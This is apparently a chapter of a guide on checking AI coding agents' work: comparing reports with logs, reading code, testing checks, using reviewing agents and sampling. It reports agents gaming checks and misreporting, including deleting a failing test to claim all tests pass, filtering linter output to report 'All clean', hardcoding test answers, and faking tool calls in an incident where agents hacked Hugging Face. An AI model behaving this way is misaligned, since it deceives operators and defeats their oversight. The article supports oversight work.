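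An entry in the record supports a claim in the agent's report only if both concern the same thing in the same state. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production. The health check had succeeded, but it had run on the version before the fix. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish what influenced an agent from what supports its conclusion, since a command's output can lead an agent to a decision without justifying it.

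Suppose the agent that wrote the faulty shop discount finishes with this report: "I read all 14 files in the checkout folder. Orders of €100 or more now get the discount. All tests pass. Checkout is as fast as before. The change is on pull request 41."

| Claim | Entry that would have to exist | What the log contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 14 files | Text from each of the 14 | Text from 11 | Contradicted |
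| Discount applies from €100 | A €100 order getting the discount | A test with a €100 order failing, and no later edit to the discount code | Contradicted |
| All tests pass | A full test run after the last edit, with no failures | Such a run: 311 passed, none failed | Supported |
| Checkout is as fast as before | Timings before and after the change | A subagent's message to that effect, but no timings | Without evidence |
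| Change is on pull request 41 | A push, and a lookup showing the new commit on that request | Both | Supported |

The three missing files are evidence against the first claim only because this log covers everything the agent read. If subagents keep their own logs, the operator has to gather those too, as Smyth and colleagues did before measuring coverage. Otherwise, a file that a subagent read would look unread.

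A claim without evidence may still be true. Checkout may well be as fast as before, but nobody has measured it. If speed matters, the operator can have the agent time checkout and can then look for the timings in the log, since asking the agent whether it is sure would only produce another claim.

### When a true claim misleads

The third claim in the example is true, but it is the most misleading of the five. An earlier run in the same log had 312 tests, and only the operator's test with an order of exactly €100 failed. The agent deleted that test and ran the rest, which all passed.

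The operator can catch this by comparing the number of tests with the number in the previous run. The operator can also check that the agent ran the full set after its last edit. Holloran has agents run exactly the command that the automated checks will run, and requires the literal summary line from the test program as proof. This helps, but an agent can type a summary line without running the tests, so the operator should take the line from the log.

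Supervisors should read the command as well as its output, because an accurate log can still leave out whatever the agent filtered. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a tool that checks code for errors but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". This left a line stating that 236 files had been checked and no fixes applied, and the agent reported "All clean". Later validation found a formatting error and showed that the tool prints the same line even when it has found problems.

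### What software can do, and what it misses

Scripts can do much of the work of matching a report to the record. They can list the files an agent read, confirm that a test run followed the last edit, compare test counts, and look up which commit a pull request contains. OverclaimBench measures coverage with scripts, without using a model. A model or a person has to split the report into claims and decide which entries in the record are relevant to each.

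Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which has GPT-6 Astra do both. The model receives the report and the full log up to that point, and checks for the kinds of error in their classification. They tested FaithDetector on 2,356 claims from 409 reports and compared it with simply asking the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct, compared with 60% and 79% for the simple question. Judging by the published rates, about 480 of the claims were unfaithful, and FaithDetector missed a little over 60 of them and raised about 40 false alarms. In one false alarm, it flagged a claim because nobody had confirmed that a file was there, although a standard installation command normally creates that file.

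If each of the 200 reports in the example month contains five claims, the operator has 1,000 claims to check. Checking them by hand, at a minute each, takes nearly 17 hours. At FaithDetector's rates, the operator would have about 200 alarms to check, and about 27 unfaithful claims would be missed. Checking the alarms would take a little over three hours, about a fifth of the time. That is roughly as long as reading the reports takes, and a far better use of the operator's time. But it would still take about twice as long if there were twice as many reports.

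The detector's real performance may be somewhat worse than its score. The test left out claims that the researchers couldn't settle from the records, which are the claims an operator would most want help with. The researchers also warn that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's output.

A tool that checks claims also can't catch a gap that the agent doesn't mention, as happened in more than a quarter of the incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. To find these gaps, the operator has to list each item in their original request and look for it in the log.

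The log can be false if the agent can write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, into an incident in which agents meant to run in isolation hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. This was an extreme case, but it is a good reason to keep the log where the agent can't access it.

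An operator without a detector can still check the claims that matter most. Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating on those that decide what gets accepted, merged, deployed or built upon. In the example, the operator would check the claims about the discount and the pull request before the one about the speed of the checkout. A wrong claim that this review misses may also end up in the notes that the next session reads. One agent's mistaken count of 14 to-do items was already in the project's status file when the user questioned it.

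## Reading the code the agent has changed

A work report can match the log at every point and still describe code that the operator shouldn't accept, so someone has to read the code to judge it. Reading every changed line requires less trust in the agent than any other check, but it also takes the most time.

### What a reader can find

Reading the code can reveal faults that no test covers. Suppose the agent has corrected the shop discount, so that orders of exactly €100 now qualify and every test passes. The code might still add the delivery charge before comparing the total with €100, which would give the discount to a customer who buys €95 of goods and pays €6 for delivery. The shop never intended that, but the tests don't detect it because none of them includes a delivery charge.

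The agent may also have written a 400-line system for defining discount rules when the shop has only one rule. The system works, but everyone who changes the checkout has to understand it. A worse fault would be code that calculates the discount in the customer's browser and has the server accept whatever price the browser sends. The tests pass because they send only correct prices, but a customer with some technical skill could change the price to one euro before sending it and buy anything for that amount.

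Reading the code is a good way for an operator to think of tests for the delivery charge and the browser price, but ordinary tests don't detect code that is more complicated than it needs to be.

Some developers read all the code their agent changes. One of the 17 developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed approves every line, because coworkers make decisions that rely on this developer knowing exactly how the code works.

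### The hours for 200 changes

The time for one full reading is

H = nL/v

where n is the number of changes, L the lines per change and v the lines a person reads per hour. In the example month n is 200, while L and v have to be assumptions. The 10,000 to 20,000 lines a week from Ferris and Bonilla's developer, spread over 200 changes a month, come to between 200 and 400 lines each, so 300 is a reasonable middle value. For careful reading, assume 400 lines an hour, or one line every nine seconds.

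The operator then has 60,000 lines to read, which takes 150 hours, or about a full-time month. The earlier figure of 33 hours, based on ten minutes per change, leaves only enough time to skim the code at two seconds per line.

| Lines per change | Lines in the month | Hours at 400 lines an hour | Hours at 800 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 | 50 | 25 |
| 300 | 60,000 | 150 | 75 |
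| 800 | 160,000 | 400 | 200 |

The range of change sizes is realistic. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which compares five coding agents, found that Claude Code's changes were about eight times the median size of the other groups' changes and took longer to get a first review.

These hours cover only one reading. When the operator finds a fault and asks the agent to fix it, the agent may alter other parts of the code as well, sometimes for no good reason. Two of the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study therefore reread the code after every correction. If the operator sends back a share p of the changes at each reading and rereads them in full, the total becomes

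H = nL/(v(1 − p))

If the operator sends back 30% each time, the 150 hours become about 214. Version control can reduce this by showing only the lines that have changed since the operator last read the code. But a change to one function can break another, unchanged function, so the operator sometimes has to read more than those lines.

An InfoQ article (2026) also concludes that reading every line, which it calls the "white box" approach, doesn't scale when agents can produce thousands of lines an hour.

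### What happens to the extra code in firms

Companies with many reviewers face the same limit. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which makes software that tracks engineering teams' activity. It compares the change in output at firms that adopted AI coding tools with the trend at firms that adopted them later or not at all. This comparison is fair only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the time firms need for legal approval, security checks and trials varies for reasons that have little to do with their growth.

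They published one version in August 2026 and revised it in November with five more months of data. Woodruff (2026) summarises the revision in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The table shows the estimated effects of adopting coding agents.

| | August version | November version, from Woodruff's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Firms studied | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
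| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished work | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | Longer | +56.1% from submission to approval |
| Comments in review | More | +38.6% per change |

Finished work here means issues resolved in Jira, a task-tracking program. A team resolves an issue once the code is in use. The August data had ruled out a rise of more than 12%, so the November estimate is somewhat more favourable to agents, perhaps because the agents had improved. Even so, finished work grew less than a third as much as code did. Larger tasks don't seem to explain the gap, since in August Chen and Stratton found no change in how long the average issue should take an engineer.

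*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, found a similar pattern. AI tools cumulatively increased commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by only 30%.

Chen and Stratton also estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If those estimates are right, each pull request took about 6% more review labour, since the number of pull requests rose by only 35.7%.

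### More code or worse drafts

The increase in pull requests can't easily explain the whole slowdown in reviews at these firms, and each change may also have needed more work. The increase might by itself explain why submitted code waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, but the active part of the review also took 58.5% longer, and reviewers left more comments on each change. Overloaded reviewers would more likely have said less about each one.

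In the August version, Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of code updates needed revisions. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of that version, reports that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled while pull request size stayed flat. It concludes that draft quality is a more likely cause of the delay than volume. That conclusion is a little too strong, because reviewers still have more to read if the number of pull requests grows and their size doesn't change. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can affect both the amount of code and its quality, and Woodruff reads the November version as attributing the delay to both.

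Stricter review may also explain part of the change. An engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton said the company began requiring senior approval for all AI-generated code after some of it caused outages. *Not All Agents Are Equal* also gives some reason to doubt that agents write worse code than people. In popular open-source projects, agents' changes had security warning signs no more often than human changes and needed no more follow-up work per line. But follow-up work comes after reviewers have had a chance to send code back, so it is weak evidence about first drafts.

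The number of changes and the quality of the drafts probably both contribute to the delay, though the published estimates don't show how much each adds. An operator can ask the agent for fewer changes if there are too many, or have it test and simplify each draft before handing it over if the drafts are poor.

Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly after firms adopted agents. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers are catching faults and sending the code back, which fits the rise in comments. As Woodruff admits, though, bug reports are a poor measure of serious outages, and firms that pay to measure their engineering are probably more disciplined than most.

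The model also projects that software output will rise 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff worries that companies will get the faster approvals by reading less. Approval times alone would not distinguish that from a real improvement.

### What reviewers say they understand

Surveys suggest that many reviewers already approve code they only partly understand. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits from the message that human reviewers can't keep up.

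In the survey, 45% of respondents said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Thirty-eight percent said review cycles had slowed since the adoption of AI tools, and 25% said they had sped up. Two thirds said pull requests had grown, which is hard to reconcile with the flat size that Pipeline Mag describes. The survey records impressions, and developers who face a longer queue may also remember changes as larger than they were.

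The survey answers about understanding are more worrying. While 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, only 26% were very confident they understood it as thoroughly as human-written code, and 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. Someone who understands only the intent of the discount code could approve "greater than" where it should be "greater than or equal to". Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the design and what it could break.

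### Four shortcuts

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed their 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found four shortcuts the developers used to review finished work when they couldn't read everything.

Some developers took the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done. One said, "I just look at the plan", and didn't care what the agent did in between. A developer who reads only the plan would miss any departure from it, because departures show only in the code and the log. The shop's plan may correctly say "€100 or more" while the code applies a different rule. Oota and colleagues and Felder and colleagues both found that agents depart from plans, often enough to make this a poor shortcut.

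Developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the source code as a "complete black box". This is reasonable if the tests are good and don't come from the agent alone, but the operator still loses the chance to notice anything the tests don't cover, such as the price calculated in the browser.

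Many developers skimmed the code. One looked over the name and inputs of each function before submitting code, and asked the agent about any that seemed unnecessary. This can reveal needless complexity in a few minutes, but it doesn't check individual lines, including the comparison with €100. How much skimming reveals depends on what the developer skims. The same person also compared the agent's work with its stated reasoning and concluded that it "did the right thing based on what it said". Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. A diagram can make missing parts obvious, but if the agent has misunderstood the code, the diagram may contain the same mistake.

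When developers worked with unfamiliar libraries or languages, they deferred to the agent instead of judging the code by their own knowledge. One said of libraries they had never used, "I usually will have to trust the model". Another shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Even this line-by-line review depended on trust, because the developer would probably have approved a wrong line that looked just as plausible.

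Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that these four shortcuts are "necessary adaptations" rather than laziness. People have limited time and attention, and agents produce more than anyone can fully follow, so developers settle for a review that is good enough. On this view, nobody meets a standard that requires complete awareness of the agent's work. The researchers don't endorse all four shortcuts, and they invite debate about which are worth adopting and which carry risks that need to be reduced.

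An operator with 150 hours of reading and 30 hours to do it in has to leave something out, but that doesn't make every shortcut a good choice. The interviews don't measure how many faults each one lets through. An operator who skims the code still has some independent evidence, which reading only the plan doesn't provide. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks. Operators whose agents run for weeks have more to read and presumably rely on shortcuts more.

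### Losing track of the code

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that people should stop reading routine changes. It claims that agents can now do everything review is for, including finding defects, enforcing conventions, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of how the software is changing. It also argues that requiring a person to review agent-written code gives an "appearance of assurance" and delays delivery. The LeadDev answers lend some support to the first objection, and the delays that Chen and Stratton measured support the second. The claim about passing on knowledge is harder to accept, because people seem to learn less about code when an agent writes it, even if the agent explains its work.

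Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (*(Im)Paired Programming*, 2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses. Half, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their files, showed them each edit and summarised what it had done. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew they would later be asked questions about the code.

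Afterwards, each student answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a particular piece was for. The agent group had finished the game faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, which is conventionally a large difference. They did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was predicting what would happen if a piece of code changed, which is probably the closest of the four to what a reviewer does.

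The students then had 20 minutes to extend their game, for example by adding a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, but only because they started with better code. When the researchers compared students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. This adjusted comparison is less reliable than the unadjusted one, because the agent had affected how accurate the first version was.

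How students reviewed the agent's edits also seemed to matter:

| What the student did with the edits | Students | Average comprehension score |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the next request, which accepted them automatically | 6 | 62% |
| Changed or rejected them | 15 | 66% |
| Accepted all of them at once | 20 | 66% |
| Accepted them file by file | 7 | 78% |

Some students appear in more than one row. The students who went through the code file by file already knew more about web programming, so this habit may not have caused their better scores. Even these students understood their code less well than the average student in the chatbot group.

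The experiment measured students' understanding after one short task with GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. It didn't measure how many faults they could find, and the students answered mostly from memory, while a reviewer normally has the code in view. A professional with years of experience with a system may lose much less understanding. But the developers in the Microsoft study described the same problem. One spent quite a bit of time trying to make a tiny change, something like a font size, in code that an agent had written.

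Firms' review capacity depends heavily on people who already know the code, who carried out 82.8% of reviews in Chen and Stratton's November data. A firm can't quickly hire more of them, and an operator working alone has no one else to ask. If the agent writes all of the checkout code for six months and the operator only skims it, the operator will know little more than a newcomer when the next change arrives. Careful reading will then take longer than the 150 hours estimated for the month, or the operator will have to trust the agent on more of what they read.

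Smaller and simpler changes should take less time to review and be easier to understand. Students whose main file had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments understood it better, but this result is tentative because the agent group had only 27 students. An operator can ask the agent for the shortest code that does the job, and can occasionally write a change by hand in the most important parts of the system.

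## Tests, monitors and second agents as reviewers

Tests, monitors and reviewing agents can check every change without anyone reading the code. But they are software too, and a broken check often looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong. The operator therefore has to spend some time making sure each check works.

### What a test compares the code with

A test compares the code's result with an expected result, so it is only as reliable as the source of that expected result. For example, the expected price of a €100 order should come from the shop's written pricing rule, not from the output of the agent's code.

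Agents write worse tests after seeing faulty code. Ferris and Bonilla cite research by Huang and colleagues in which incorrect code in the prompt made a model's tests substantially less accurate and less able to find bugs. The operator can avoid this by having a new session write the tests from the requirements before any code exists.

An agent that can edit the tests can make them pass without fixing anything. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily edit the test files or write the expected answers into the code. Both Codex and Claude Code sometimes cheated outright. Addyo's blog post *Agentic Code Review* recommends reading changed tests more carefully than changed code, because an agent may break something and then rewrite the test to expect the broken behaviour.

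Operators can keep their own tests where the agent can't change them, but an agent that can read them can still write code that fits only those tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was given the task of writing a compiler and produced a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs.

Agents also write weak tests even when they aren't trying to cheat. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had six agents write complete sets of tests for 165 open-source programs from detailed specifications. They then ran the tests on about 74 faulty versions of each program, each of which broke one requirement. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, wrote tests that caught only 55.5% of the faults.

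The tests were mostly correct, with 96% of Opus 5's passing on the fault-free version of the program, but they left too much untested. One specification required a command to accept several file paths, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test used only one, so it missed a fault that made the program ignore the second. When Opus 5 wrote the programs instead of the tests, its versions passed 92% of the reference tests. Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they can't verify.

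Tests written by people aren't necessarily better than tests written by agents. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests caught 75% of planted faults, Cursor's 65% and Codex's 55%, while tests written by people caught 57%. TestSuiteBench gives lower scores partly because its faults are narrow, and most are each caught by only one reference test.

Some tests pass even when the feature they are meant to check is missing. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that processes mail. The test used messages the program had already seen and expected a result of 0, so it still passed when the researchers replaced the whole function with a line that returns 0. In the shop, a test that checks that a €50 order gets no discount would pass even if the code never gave anyone a discount.

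Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that a test written to validate one change may reject other correct solutions. This wastes time, but at least a failing test gets someone's attention.

### Code that passes and is still wrong

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) counted 14,446 AI-written fixes that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 2,682 (18.6%) failed a stronger set of tests. The true share of faulty fixes is probably somewhat lower, because some of the stronger tests require behavior that the bug report didn't specify.

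The software's maintainers are stricter still. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have refused roughly half of those that passed the tests. That estimate allows for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had merged.

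Some of the refused changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so today's agents may well do better.

The gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests seems to widen as programs grow. Agents in SpecBench built programs ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. They nearly always passed the visible tests, which checked each feature alone, but did less well on the hidden tests, which combined features. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap was about 27 percentage points larger for every tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small programs had large gaps too.

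The delivery-charge fault in the shop's discount is an example, because the discount and the delivery charge pass when tested separately and fail only when tested together.

### A healthcare platform that agents built and reviewed

The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study relied on tests and reviewing agents because she had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't have built the platform alone. The platform helps a healthcare practice with notes, scheduling and payroll, and runs background jobs such as backups and audits. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and, where they could, compared her account with six months of project records.

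She described each feature she wanted and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. The agent wrote the code, which had to pass the project's tests. A second agent, which had not seen the conversation, reviewed the change. The change then went to staging, a private copy of the platform where she could try it herself. Nothing reached the live platform without her approval, and the agents had no access to live data.

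At the end of a session, agents could propose lessons for later work, and she decided which ones to store. She also had newly started agents run wider audits. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, without showing any model the others' answers. She left the writing and much of the technical review to agents, but kept control of what entered production and what the agents carried into later sessions.

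When she confirmed a fault, she had the agent fix it, look for similar faults elsewhere and, where appropriate, add a test. Ferris and Bonilla compared the checks that had built up this way with four references: two lists of security risks from the non-profit OWASP, a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses, and the security rule under US health-privacy law. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%, although nobody had consulted the references while building the checks.

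That is a good result for someone without training, but it doesn't show that the platform was secure. Fifteen items had no check, and a check that covers an item may still not work. The references are also public, so they were probably in the models' training data.

Several checks did fail:

- Some backup monitors looked only at whether intermediate steps had happened, and did not establish that a usable backup existed.
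- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so missing checks disappeared from the total.
- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

Staging worked well for features the operator could see and try. The clearest failures were in things she couldn't see, such as backups and audits, where she had only the software's own reports that nothing was wrong.

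This is one project with no comparison group, so it can't show that the workflow reduced the number of faults. The operator also helped create the process she describes and may have presented it too favourably. The failures she reports are more convincing than the successes because she had little reason to invent them.

### Testing the checks

The best way to test a check is to plant a fault that it should catch. The healthcare operator did this with her tests, explaining, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." In the shop, the operator can have the agent copy the code, change "greater than or equal to" to "greater than" in the copy, and run the tests there. The test with an order of exactly €100 should fail. The operator should choose the fault and confirm the failure in the log, because an agent that misunderstands the rule may plant a fault that its own tests happen to catch.

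A backup monitor needs to be tested with a different fault, such as an empty backup file. A monitor that checks only for the message "backup finished" will still report success, which shows that it is checking the wrong thing. A better monitor restores the latest backup on a spare machine and checks for a record that should be there.

When the agent fixes a bug, that bug can serve as the planted fault, since a good test should fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. According to *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026), the code owners who review AI-written fixes strongly prefer those that come with such a test.

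The operator also needs proof that the check ran. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an earlier study of AI reviewers and found that part of that study's published test code defined the comparisons but never ran them. One planted fault would have revealed the problem. The log should show when each check last ran and how many items it examined, and an alarm should go off if an expected run doesn't happen.

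Missing results should count as failures. Suppose a project has 100 checks and ten stop returning results. If 88 of the other 90 pass, dividing by 90 gives a pass rate of 98%. Dividing by 100 gives 88%, which is low enough that someone will look for the missing ten. This works only if the total comes from a fixed list of checks, not from the results that arrive.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the same mistake in its own records. Fourteen AI reviews had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, and the original scoring had counted them as reviews that found nothing wrong.

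The operator should also limit what a check can trigger. A new monitor can start by only sending alerts. Once it has caught planted faults without raising many false alarms, the operator can let it block changes, since a block is easy to reverse. Automatic repairs to a live system need more caution. The healthcare monitor would probably have caused less disruption if it had been allowed only one repair attempt before alerting a person. The action classifier in Claude Code is limited to allowing or blocking actions.

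Testing the checks takes time, but mostly when a check is new or has changed. If the shop has 40 checks and each takes 15 minutes to test, the operator spends ten hours on the initial testing, however many code changes the checks are later run on.

### What a fresh session changes

A reviewing agent can look for faults that nobody has thought to test for. It can be the same model that wrote the code, but it should start in a new session, because models judge their own work more leniently in the conversation where they produced it.

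In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write fixes for real bugs and rate how likely each fix was to be correct. In a new conversation, a model had a 99% chance of rating a randomly chosen good fix above a randomly chosen bad one. When the model wrote and rated the fix in the same reply, the chance fell to 89%, mostly because it overrated its bad fixes. The effect depended on whether the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

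The effect on reviews may be smaller. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work, including code and technical documents. Song scored each review by combining the share of errors it found with the share of its findings that were right. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly lower than the new session's score. A new session is still worth using because it takes almost no extra effort.

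A reviewer in a new session needs to know what the code is for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself. If a shop wants to discount orders of €100 or more but the code discounts only orders above €100, the code is still consistent, and the reviewer needs the shop's rule to see the mistake. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a model judged whether code broke explicit written requirements and agreed with the majority of human experts 85% of the time.

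### How often AI reviewers are right

AI reviewers do very well on small, self-contained programming exercises. In Farrag's experiment, six models accepted about 1% of the faulty programs and rejected 4% to 6% of the correct ones, depending on the prompt.

Shen and colleagues set a harder task, in which three Claude models reviewed 90 AI-written fixes to Django, a large web framework. All 90 had passed their original tests, but the researchers judged 55 faulty and 35 correct. Each model reviewed every fix at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering, and could run the code and write its own tests.

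| Reviewer | Effort | Faulty fixes accepted | Correct fixes rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | $0.04 |
| | Medium | 47% | 6% | $0.09 |
| | High | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | $0.02 |
| | Medium | 60% | 9% | $0.03 |
| | High | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | under $0.01 |
| | Medium | 64% | 20% | under $0.01 |
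| | High | 51% | 11% | under $0.01 |

These reviewers may be better than they look in the table. For 32 of the 55 faulty fixes, the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the failing test checked, so accepting the fix may have been reasonable. Only six fixes clearly broke a requirement in the report, and Opus at medium effort accepted one of them. But six is too few for a reliable rate, and a model judged what the reports required.

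In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a faulty fix, the reviewer described the fault but approved the code anyway. An operator who sees only "pass" won't learn about the fault. It may be worth having the reviewer put specific doubts about the code's behaviour in a separate list, at least for code that handles money or personal data.

If the benchmark's rates held in the example month, 37 of the 200 changes would be faulty despite passing their tests. Opus at medium effort would reject about 20 of these and approve the other 17, and it would also reject about nine sound changes. Reviewing all 200 would cost around $19. The operator would need nearly five hours to read the 29 rejected changes at ten minutes each, but most can go back to the agent first, so the operator only has to settle cases where the agent and the reviewer still disagree.

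Reviewers that comment on whole pull requests produce a lot of noise. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), by the makers of one such tool, compared it with Claude Code using several models. Only 7% to 38% of the comments matched a known problem, and the reviews found 12% to 29% of the known problems. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a score combining these two measures fell from 0.847 on artificial bugs to 0.066 on real pull requests. Scores on real code can be too low, because a correct comment counts as a false alarm if the fault isn't on the benchmark's list. Even so, success on artificial bugs is weak evidence of how a reviewer will do on a large, messy change.

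A reviewer that rewrites the code can make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model solve 116 programming problems and another return a final version without running any code. When Claude Opus 4.7 revised GPT-5.5's solutions, the share that were correct rose from 72% to 90%. With the roles reversed, the share fell from 91% to 83%. It is safer to have the reviewer comment, let the original agent make the change, and then rerun all the tests.

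### When two reviewers agree

Two approvals are strong evidence only if the reviewers tend to miss different things. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Opus at medium effort missed 47% of the 55 faulty fixes and Haiku at high effort missed 51%. If their mistakes had been independent, about 13 of the faulty fixes (24%) would have got past both reviewers. The published counts imply that 21 did. In the example month, adding Haiku after Opus would reduce the missed faults from 17 to 14, rather than to the 9 expected if their mistakes were independent.

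Some of the overlap may come from the fixes, which could be hard for any reviewer or have doubtful labels. But two models from one family also share much of their training and may misread a requirement in the same way. In the healthcare project, the agents that reviewed changes and ran audits were all Claude models, like the agent that wrote the code. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that these agents may have had the same blind spots.

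Reviewing with a second model from another company helps somewhat. In Song's experiment, separate sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while Claude shared 37% to 46% with models from other companies. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing models. Only a third of the reviewed work was code, and on code Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4.

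addyo makes a stronger case for variety, based on an engineer's trial of four commercial review tools on 146 pull requests. Only one tool flagged each of 93.4% of the 617 places that the tools marked between them. This shows that the tools comment on different things, but the figure includes false alarms, and tools that raise different false alarms could still miss the same faults.

Studies outside programming also suggest that different companies' models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, so agreement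 between better models may not be stronger evidence that they are right.

Agreement between two models is weak evidence that the code is correct when the models are related, when neither has the requirements, or when one has seen the other's verdict. It is stronger evidence if at least one has run the code and can show a result that would have been different if the code were wrong. Disagreement is often more useful because it gives the operator a short list of changes to look at.

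Operators can also test reviewing agents by submitting ten changes with known faults from their own project, such as the discount that excludes orders of exactly €100, along with ten sound changes. If both reviewers approve the same four faulty changes, the second has added nothing on those four. Operators can then give the reviewers clearer requirements, try a different model, or write tests for that kind of fault.

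## Choosing how many results to spot-check, and which

Tests and reviewing agents miss some faults, and the operator has time to read only a fraction of the 200 changes. A spot check is a close look at a sample to judge the rest. Auditors and border inspectors rely on spot checks because they can't examine every invoice or open every crate, and their methods need little change to apply to an agent's work.

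### The chance of finding at least one fault

Let p be the share of changes that are faulty, and s the reader's detection rate. A change picked at random has a probability of ps of being faulty and of the reader noticing. The chance that the reader finds nothing wrong with it is therefore 1 − ps, and the chance of finding nothing in n changes is (1 − ps)^n. This leaves

P = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

as the chance of finding at least one fault. The same formula appears in IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), an international standard for checking plant shipments for pests, where s has the name "efficacy of detection".

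Suppose 5% of changes are faulty. A reader who never misses a fault has a 64% chance of finding at least one by reading 20 changes, and needs to read 59 for a 95% chance. A reader who recognises only half of the faulty changes has a 40% chance after reading 20, and needs to read 119 for a 95% chance. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance when the body of work is large.

| Share of changes that are faulty | Reader recognises all | Recognises 80% | Recognises 50% |
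|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 748 | 1,197 |

Halving the detection rate, s, lowers the chance of finding a fault about as much as halving the number of faults, so plans can be compared roughly by n times s, where n is the number of changes read. In 30 hours, an operator can read 40 changes at 45 minutes each or 180 at ten minutes each. If careful reading catches 80% of faulty changes and quick reading catches 20%, the two plans do about equally well (40 × 0.8 = 32 and 180 × 0.2 = 36). But quick reading may always miss some faults, such as a discount that counts the delivery charge towards the €100. For those faults s is zero, and reading more changes in the same way doesn't help.

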